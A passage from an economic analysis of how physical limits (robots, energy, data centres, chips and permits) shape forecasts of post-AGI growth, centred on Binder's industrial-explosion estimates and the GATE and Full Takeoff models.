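| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 more years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 more years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 more years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 more years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 more years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most likely take four to five years. He estimates an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years, so the one-year rows represent slower construction than he expects. Saving more than about 70% of GDP hardly helps, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster.

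Dismantling existing assets to reuse their materials would also do little to speed up the expansion. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of that is housing, shops and offices. People still use most of these buildings, and a house contains little that would help build a steelworks. Even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the materials, energy supply would double only a few months sooner.

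In the model, the United States alone has 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Binder finds this broadly comparable to the worldwide production that Denain and Rivière consider plausible once the first factories are running. This suggests that his early figures are ambitious, particularly if other countries want robots too.

### Why GATE's capital grows more slowly

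With GATE's default settings, physical capital grows at a rate of 15.5% if the world invests all its current output. Binder's first estimate, which assumes free labour and current utilisation, is almost four times as high.

| Calculation | Growth of capital with all output invested |
|---|---|
| GATE's default settings | 15.5% |
| Without adjustment costs | 18% |
| Also with a capital stock of $300 trillion instead of $450 trillion | 30% |
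| Binder, with free labour and current utilisation | 61% |

The third row uses the corrected capital stock from the earlier discussion of GATE. The first two changes together bring GATE's rate about halfway to Binder's in proportional terms. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in what the economy has to build.

GATE treats capital as a single stock, so doubling it means doubling homes, shops and hospitals too. In Binder's calculation, only the capital that helps make more capital has to double, so housing and consumer industries can stay the same size. He counts about $34 trillion of US capital, made up of business equipment and structures plus public roads, water systems and power supply. The fastest-growing economy in his calculation also puts much more of its capital into industries such as machinery, where a dollar of capital produces a lot each year.

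Likewise, the $200 of machines in the steelworks example can grow at 10% or 40% a year, depending on where they are. A model with one total for capital can't represent this difference.

For the first few years, though, GATE's rate is close to Binder's results. If energy supply doubles in 4.3 years, it grows by an average of 16% a year. During the second doubling, the rate is about 30%. A user of GATE who froze capital growth at 15.5% would therefore roughly match Binder's energy growth at first, then fall increasingly behind. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since one figure is for the world and the other for the United States, and GATE's rate rises once digital workers increase output.

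The estimates depend less on the country than on what is counted. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for other rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data look faulty, the rates range from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France and average 0.54. The same method gives 0.54 for the United States, slightly below the detailed estimate. He found no reliable data for China but expects a somewhat higher rate there because its industries use more labour and less capital.

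### Full automation and the planner

Binder's estimate of four to five years begins when AI and robots can already replace workers throughout industry. It therefore excludes the time needed to develop robots that can repair a furnace or wire a substation, and to learn how to run the first robot factories. But firms might start building more machinery and power stations before full automation, which would shorten the transition. Binder mentions both effects but doesn't estimate either.

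His estimate doesn't require full automation in the strict sense, because the growth rate he calculates doesn't depend on whether robots can replace doctors or babysitters. But in mining, manufacturing, construction and utilities, robots must be able to do even the hardest jobs, or people must do the ones robots can't.

Assuming a planner is also generous, because real firms would compete for the same machine tools without knowing what others were about to build. Binder expects this competition to raise the prices of physical goods at first, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

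A simpler calculation of his does without the planner. Investors put a share f of GDP into a separate automated economy every year, and that economy reinvests everything it makes. If M is its growth rate and k is the amount of capital needed per dollar of annual output, total output doubles after

ln(1 + k × M / f) / M years

With M at 0.59 and k at 3, this takes 4.5 years if investors contribute 13% of GDP, 8.8 years if they contribute 1%, and 12.7 years if they contribute 0.1%. Weak coordination could delay the first doubling by several years, but a small group of determined investors could still bring it about. The formula assumes that money can buy whatever the new economy needs, which is least plausible in the first few years.

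### Fixed techniques and hidden shortages

The main estimates in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* assume that robots take over today's jobs and that nobody improves how the work is done. This probably makes his growth rates too low, because an economy without human workers would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. He calculates that removing such things would raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, before allowing for depletion or consumption.

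He also considers returning to older techniques. A steel mill from 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which would be an advantage if cheap robots could replace the workers. Combining old methods with better management and less durable machines gives growth rates of 1 to 2 a year, or doubling times of four to eight months. Much of this gain depends on robots replacing workers at about 8% of their current wages.

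Energy could improve too. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also calculates each industry's payback time, meaning how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything used to make it. With current solar panels, the payback time for electricity generation is 1.6 years. He thinks thin panels designed to last only one year could eventually shorten this to days or weeks. But that design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, so it has little bearing on the first doubling.

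The more serious objection is that averages can hide a shortage. The table has 398 industries, but Binder's figures for how much capital they need cover only about 70 broader groups. Robots don't appear in the 2017 data, so he represents their manufacture as a mixture of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment. The calculation therefore doesn't separately account for the precision gearboxes that limit robot production.

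Chips are a likely example. Making the most advanced ones requires EUV lithography machines, which print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light. According to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, the Dutch company ASML can make about 65 of these machines a year, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. If the economy needs many more of them, producing more machinery in general won't help unless the specialised suppliers also expand.

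A reader of Binder's first study raised this problem and thought that chips might hold back growth immediately or after a few doublings. Binder, again writing as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He conceded that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a shortage could be hidden within a larger industry.

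His reply is stronger for steady growth than for the transition. Once the chip industry is large enough, firms can order machines early and maintain a steady supply. Before that, the first expansion has to wait for ASML and its suppliers to build the machines. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chips would be much easier to produce in large numbers. If those chips could run robots well enough, EUV machines would matter less.

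Money can ease some shortages faster than recent experience suggests. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that gas turbine makers together invest only about $5 billion a year. If data-centre companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generation, it calculates, the extra money would cover 20 years of that investment. Higher prices would still take time to lead to new turbine factories. The paper also suggests that the most acute shortage may be construction labour, which capable robots would relieve.

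### Land, permits and politics

Binder's equations include no limit on land. A country with enough empty space for solar panels and factories may still lack sites with water, transport and willing neighbours. His estimates of construction lags in each sector also explicitly exclude all regulatory delay and use the fastest building times that companies have achieved.

Waiting for a permit slows steady growth less than spending the same time on construction, because other projects can use the steel and concrete during the wait and firms can apply years in advance. At the start of the transition, however, few applications for robot factories would be in progress, so a two-year wait for approval could add almost two years to the first doubling.

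Forethought summarises Binder's results as roughly annual doubling even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. That can only be true if regulation delays projects but lets most of them go ahead. Discover's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy* reports that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation prevents explosive growth at up to one in three.

Binder thinks a permanent ban on robot factories would be very hard to maintain. If one US state prohibited them, companies would build them in the next, and if the United States prohibited them, China might not. He expects that some country would allow them, because it would become much richer within a few years. This argument is persuasive that growth would eventually happen somewhere, but it gives much less reason to expect that the large economies, which have the machine tools, would start building at full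 speed immediately.

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because input-output tables can show how many machines the economy could make but not whether anyone would choose to make them.

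Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also doubted that people would want so much output. One asked who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that competing countries could spend any amount on weapons, and that factories can keep buying from one another without more consumers. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. On his figures, that demand alone could absorb the growth in output for about the first nine years.

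### Do forecasts of slow growth deny full automation?

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. Binder argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that this is a claim about technology rather than economics.

One common argument for slow growth doesn't affect Binder's estimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points to evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, so each new idea takes more effort to find. That could prevent growth that depends on a stream of inventions, but Binder assumes no new ideas after the invention of capable AI and robots.

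Low savings alone also don't convincingly explain slow growth. With the formula above, an η of 1.5 and a maximum growth rate of 0.59, people would have to discount the future by about 55% a year to choose growth of only 3% a year. In Binder's transition model, energy supply doubles in under six years, an average of about 12% a year, even if people consume 80% of GDP. This result leaves out construction lags.

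But his claim depends on what a forecast measures and when it ends. A ten-year forecast can include full automation in the eighth year and still show little effect on growth, because the automated economy would only just have started to build its machinery industry. Someone could also believe that robots will be able to do every job but that governments won't let firms use them freely, which is a prediction about politics and investment.

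The estimated growth rate also depends on how output is measured. Binder deliberately estimates physical production without converting it into GDP, which economists usually forecast. Suppose that production of machine-made goods grows by 80% a year, while people also pay for a fixed supply of services that they want other people to provide. If goods account for 30% of spending, measured output grows by about 24%. If goods become so cheap that they account for only 5%, it grows by 4%, even though production of goods is still growing by 80%.

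Binder's claim therefore holds for a narrower group of forecasts. His figures are a strong challenge to forecasts that physical production will grow by only a few per cent a year for decades after robots have taken over mining, construction and manufacturing. Anyone making such a forecast would have to explain why the owners of machines that can reproduce themselves in a year or two would build so few of them.

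## What physical limits do to the forecast dates

Physical limits delay the four events by very different amounts. AGI needs chips and electricity but doesn't depend on automating manual work, so forecasts that ignore manual work probably date AGI only slightly too early. The date by which machines actually do all the work is pushed back much further. In the two cases worked through below, it comes 7 and 24 years after AGI.

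### Money for chips

In GATE and the Full Takeoff Model, manual work affects the AGI date mainly through the investment loop, in which automation raises output and the extra output pays for more compute. If people still have to do the manual work, output eventually reaches a ceiling and this loop weakens.

At first, though, AI companies don't need output to grow, because they can take a larger share of what the world already produces. *GATE* starts with compute investment of $200 billion a year, against world output of $110 trillion:

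200 billion / 110 trillion = 0.18%

A hundredfold rise would bring annual spending on compute to $20 trillion, or 18% of output if the economy did not grow. Economic growth alone could raise this spending much less. By GATE's equation, unlimited desk work by AI raises output only about 4.5-fold with today's machines and buildings, so spending on compute would also rise 4.5-fold if its share of output stayed constant. The launch post for *GATE* describes simulations in which this spending passes 10% of world output before AI has produced much of value. The model's planner diverts the money from ordinary capital because the later gains are so large.

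Actual spending has moved in the same direction. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, expects the 14 largest listed data-centre operators to spend close to $750 billion this year, up from just under $450 billion last year. The $750 billion is about 0.7% of world output, nearly four times GATE's starting share, although some of it is unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%.

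If spending kept growing by two thirds a year, it would reach $20 trillion in about six and a half years. That is hard to believe, because the world saves only about 27% of its output, and AI would need two thirds of those savings. Companies are already running short of their own money. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), find that the largest AI spenders plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, which will absorb almost all the cash their businesses generate. If lenders and shareholders were willing to fund AI spending only up to 5% of world output, it could still rise sevenfold from its present level. After that it could grow only as fast as output, so a ceiling on output would also limit AI spending.

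Even then, the effect on chips would be modest. In GATE's formula, the cost of computing hardware rises so steeply with spending that raising spending from $200 billion to $20 trillion a year makes the stock of chips grow only about four times as fast. Cutting spending from $20 trillion to $10 trillion reduces the number of new chips by 17%.

A shortage of chips also costs less time than one might expect, because effective compute is growing so quickly. If it grows by a factor of G each year, having only 1/s of the expected amount delays AGI by

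ln(s) / ln(G) years

In Epoch AI's October estimate, the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year. Studies cited in *GATE* find that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. If the halving takes a year, G is 2.5 × 2 = 5. Half as many chips would then delay AGI by five months, and a tenth as many would delay it by 17 months.

### Data centres and electricity

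AGI also depends more directly on physical production, because it requires building data centres and supplying them with power. If construction or power supply slows the growth of compute year after year, the delay to AGI keeps getting longer.

The fastest builders take just over a year to get one of the largest AI data centres from the start of construction to operation, while others take up to about 3.6 years, according to Epoch AI figures cited in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the total capacity of advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, a doubling time of less than a year.

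These build times leave out some of the waiting. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction, so it misses any earlier years spent looking for a site or a power supply. Its dates also rely partly on company plans. Projects that never start don't appear at all. *US Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays* (Gittelsohn, 2026) reports the first fall in US data-centre construction since 2020. Spencer and Singh report that local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025.

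Electricity usually takes longer than the building. The first row of the table comes from GlobeSt and the others from Spencer and Singh.

| What the project needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| A grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

A company can order or apply for all of these at once, so its total wait is the longest single wait, usually the one for a grid connection. Some US developers are trying to avoid the queue by generating their own power from gas, but they need turbines, and orders for those rose 70% in 2025. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, because AI computing makes its power use fluctuate sharply. The agency expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. For comparison,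 Arnold counts over 23 GW of data-centre capacity already under construction worldwide.

Part of the grid delay comes from rules and procedures. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in connection queues, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and data centres. It estimates that regulatory reform and better use of existing lines could connect up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term. Governments that wanted AGI sooner could therefore shorten the wait considerably without building much.

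Chip factories are a separate limit. They take about two years to build, and analysts cited by Spencer and Singh say current memory production can equip at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027.

At current prices, GATE's early investment would buy far more servers than the power system could support. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so $750 billion buys about 17 GW. The $20 trillion a year that GATE's planner invests almost immediately would buy about 450 GW. Running those servers would take about an eighth of the world's present electricity supply, and the planner would add that much demand every year. World electricity demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). GATE's steep hardware costs prevent purchases on that scale,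 but the model has no limit on electricity.

The IEA expects the electricity used by AI data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25% a year, down from 50% in 2025. If that forecast is right and each unit of electricity runs 20% more computing every year, computing power would grow by only about 50% a year. If better algorithms still doubled its effect every year, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of fivefold.

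| Further rise in effective compute that AGI needs | At fivefold growth | At threefold growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 4.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000-fold | 4.3 years | 6.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 200-million-fold | 11.9 years | 17.4 years | 5.5 years |

The last row is GATE's default requirement, counted from the start of 2025, after allowing for the gain from running AI longer on each job. Slow construction therefore adds the most delay to forecasts that put AGI far off. If AGI needs only 100 times more effective compute, the delay is little more than a year.

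These estimated delays are probably too long. A company short of power can give its largest training run priority and ration everything else, and the biggest site has been growing faster than the total. The 20% improvement is also a cautious assumption. But there may be a limit that more power stations can't remove. Research cited in *GATE* suggests that the time needed to move data between chips could severely restrict training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. GATE's default threshold of 10^36.5 falls to about 10^30 FLOP of actual computing, which is within that range, if algorithms reach the model's limit and AI runs for as long as the model allows.

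### From AGI to a billion robots

After AGI, the date when machines *can* do every task depends on how soon robots learn the remaining manual jobs. It hardly depends on mass production, because companies can train and test robots with a fleet of thousands.

The date by which machines actually do every task also depends on how long it takes to build the robots and to expand energy and machinery. Some of this work can happen simultaneously, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of these times. Robot makers can order gearboxes and build factories while engineers are still improving the software. Power companies can expand while robot production rises. But few firms will pay for millions of robots that can't yet do useful work, and the energy industry can't expand at the speed Binder calculates until robots can do its jobs.

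Both cases below start when AI can do every cognitive task but isn't yet good at controlling robots. They assume that a billion robots are enough and that few wear out before the billionth is built.

The short case assumes that:

- AGI solves robot control quickly, and robots master the last manual jobs after two years.
- Robot makers start expanding on the day AGI arrives and have built 10 million robots about three years later, slightly faster than Denain and Rivière consider plausible.
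- Robots then build more robots. The first doubling takes a year, costs halve with every three doublings, and owners reinvest everything, so robots pass a billion in another 3.9 years.
- Energy supply starts its rapid expansion in year 2 and doubles in 4.3 years, as in Binder's model with a 50% savings rate and six-month lags.

The long case assumes that:

- Robots need ten years of practice and trials, and nobody expands production in advance.
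- Robot makers then spend three years building capacity. They produce 2 million robots in the following year, and annual production doubles every 16 months, so the billionth robot comes about 11 years after capacity is ready.
- Energy supply doubles in 6.7 years, Binder's figure for a 30% savings rate and one-year lags, after a two-year wait for permits.

| Step | Short case | Long case |
|---|---|---|
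| Robots learn the last manual jobs | Years 0 to 2 | Years 0 to 10 |
| Robot makers build up capacity | Years 0 to 3 | Years 10 to 13 |
| Robots reach a billion | Years 3 to 7 | Years 13 to 24 |
| Energy supply doubles | Years 2 to 6 | Years 10 to 19 |
| Machines do all the work | Year 7 | Year 24 |

If each step had to wait for the one before, the totals would be 13 and 33 years.

Energy doesn't add to the total in either case, because its supply doubles before the billionth robot arrives. A rough calculation suggests that one doubling would be enough to power the robots. If each robot uses half a kilowatt for its body and one kilowatt for its computing, 20 hours a day, a billion robots would use about 11,000 terawatt-hours a year, or a third of the world's electricity today. If electricity supply doubled in 4.3 years, it would grow by that much in under two years. At the present growth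 rate of 3.6% a year, this would take more than eight years, even if robots got all the new electricity.

But the overlap may be less complete than it appears in the table. Robot factories, power stations and data centres all need steel, motors and construction crews, so expanding one can slow the others. The true totals probably lie between the totals that assume overlap and the sums.

The next table changes one assumption of the long case at a time.

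| Change to the long case | Machines do all the work |
|---|---|
| None | Year 24 |
| No wait for energy permits | Year 24 |
| Robot production doubles every 12 months | Year 22 |
| Robots are good enough for factories and warehouses by year 4, so makers expand from then | Year 18 |
| Robots master the last jobs in two years | Year 16 |

The fourth row is the most realistic change. Robots will almost certainly learn to move boxes before they can repair old plumbing. Money from the easy jobs can pay for factories while robots learn the hard ones. The last row shows why it matters so much whether AGI can solve robot control quickly.

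The delay caused by robots also depends on when AGI arrives. Both cases describe AGI that arrives within the next few years, when robots are still rare. If it arrived in 2045, the median date in the Full Takeoff Model, robot makers would have had almost two more decades of ordinary progress. Even if annual production only doubled every three years from about 54,000 humanoids in 2026, it would exceed 4 million by then. Davidson's definition of AGI also includes deciding how to move, so those robots would need much less training. The allowance for robots should therefore be longest for early AGI forecasts, and adding 24 years to 2045 would be a mistake.

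If people insisted on a human priest or judge, a forecast that machines will do *every* task could fail in any of these cases, no matter how cheap robots were.

### When growth speeds up

Rapid growth could begin before there are many robots, so a model that omits robots doesn't necessarily predict too early a start. Its larger error may be in how long the growth lasts.

Without robots, growth of 30% a year could last almost nine years if machines and buildings multiplied along with output, as calculated earlier. If the stock of machines and buildings stayed at today's level, output would reach the 4.5-fold ceiling in less than six years. If, in addition, displaced desk workers didn't move to manual jobs, growth would last three and a half years.

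Robots could later start a second period of rapid growth. In Binder's model with six-month lags, energy supply doesn't grow by 30% a year until its second doubling, which in the short case starts around year 6. The first period of rapid growth could still be under way by then, so growth might not slow down between the two.

In the long case, unlimited desk work could raise output quickly for six to nine years, but robots would only start to arrive in large numbers after year 13, leaving a gap. Energy supply would finish its first doubling in year 19. The second doubling would take more than three years, so energy supply would still be growing by less than 30% a year. GDP might boom, grow more slowly for a decade or more, and then boom again. A model in which chips can do manual work would instead show one continuous acceleration.

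This calculation applies GATE's equation to an economy that has never existed, so the exact lengths mean little. Better management of human workers could also fill some of the gap. But a forecast of 30% growth in a particular year is very weak evidence of when robots will take over manual work.

### Omissions that make forecasts too late

GATE also leaves out some things that would bring its dates forward. The most important for AGI is a lower compute requirement than the one GATE takes from Cotra's 2020 estimates. At fivefold annual growth in effective compute, lowering the requirement from GATE's default of 10^36.5 FLOP to the lowest setting, 10^33, brings the final date forward by five years, about as much as slow data-centre construction delays it in the last row of the earlier table.

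The default may be too high. With it, AI can't do any new tasks until effective compute is about 250 times what it was at the start of 2025, even if AI runs for as long as possible on each job. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, it reaches that level in the middle of 2028. Yet Spencer and Singh report that the revenue of major AI providers rose fivefold in a single year. Some of that growth must come from more people using AI for the same tasks, but it is hard to defend a model in which AI can't do any new tasks for more than three years.

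GATE also holds technology outside AI constant. This matters a lot for growth but little for the date of AGI, for the same reason that a ceiling on output matters little. If AI research made the rest of the economy 5% more productive each year, output would be 63% higher after ten years. If compute were growing fivefold a year, spending 63% more on it would bring AGI forward by less than four months, even if chip prices didn't rise. The effect on robots could be much larger, because the same research might produce better batteries, cheaper gearboxes and more durable hands. GATE leaves out progress outside AI partly because many plausible settings would make output infinite in finite time, which its method for finding the best plan can't easily handle.

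Other simplifications make the dates too early. GATE's planner counts every benefit of research, including what a company's competitors learn from it, so it invests more than real firms would. An optional setting divides the effective research budget by eight, which slows improvements in hardware and algorithms by about a quarter under the model's formula. Another setting makes investors more cautious by letting them doubt whether AI will ever automate everything.

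The errors about AGI may therefore roughly cancel out, but the robot delay isn't offset in the same way. If AGI needs less compute than GATE assumes, it arrives sooner and robot makers have less time to prepare, so the gap between AGI and full automation could grow.

### What the published tests vary

None of the published tests of GATE or the Full Takeoff Model described here isolates the effect of physical work. Davidson's runs with and without AI's boost to the economy and research come closest to testing the investment loop, but the runs without it also remove AI's boost to software research, which needs no robots.

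*GATE* lets users compare runs with different adjustment costs for capital and offers low, middle and high settings based on published estimates. These settings change how expensive it is to expand capital quickly, but they don't delay the automation of manual work until robots are available.

The optional setting for investors' doubts measures how much the fear of a barrier to automation reduces investment. With it on, investors consider possible futures in which automation stops at, say, 60%. The setting doesn't block any tasks, and in the simulation itself AI always goes on to automate everything.

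Users can also make tasks harder to substitute for one another by lowering ρ to as little as −5. At that setting, if 40% of tasks stay with people and everyone moves into them, total work rises only threefold, compared with tenfold at the default. This makes partial automation much less valuable, but the limit still disappears as soon as AI has enough compute for the last task. Testing physical work properly would require giving manual tasks their own stock of robots, starting near zero, and running the model again.
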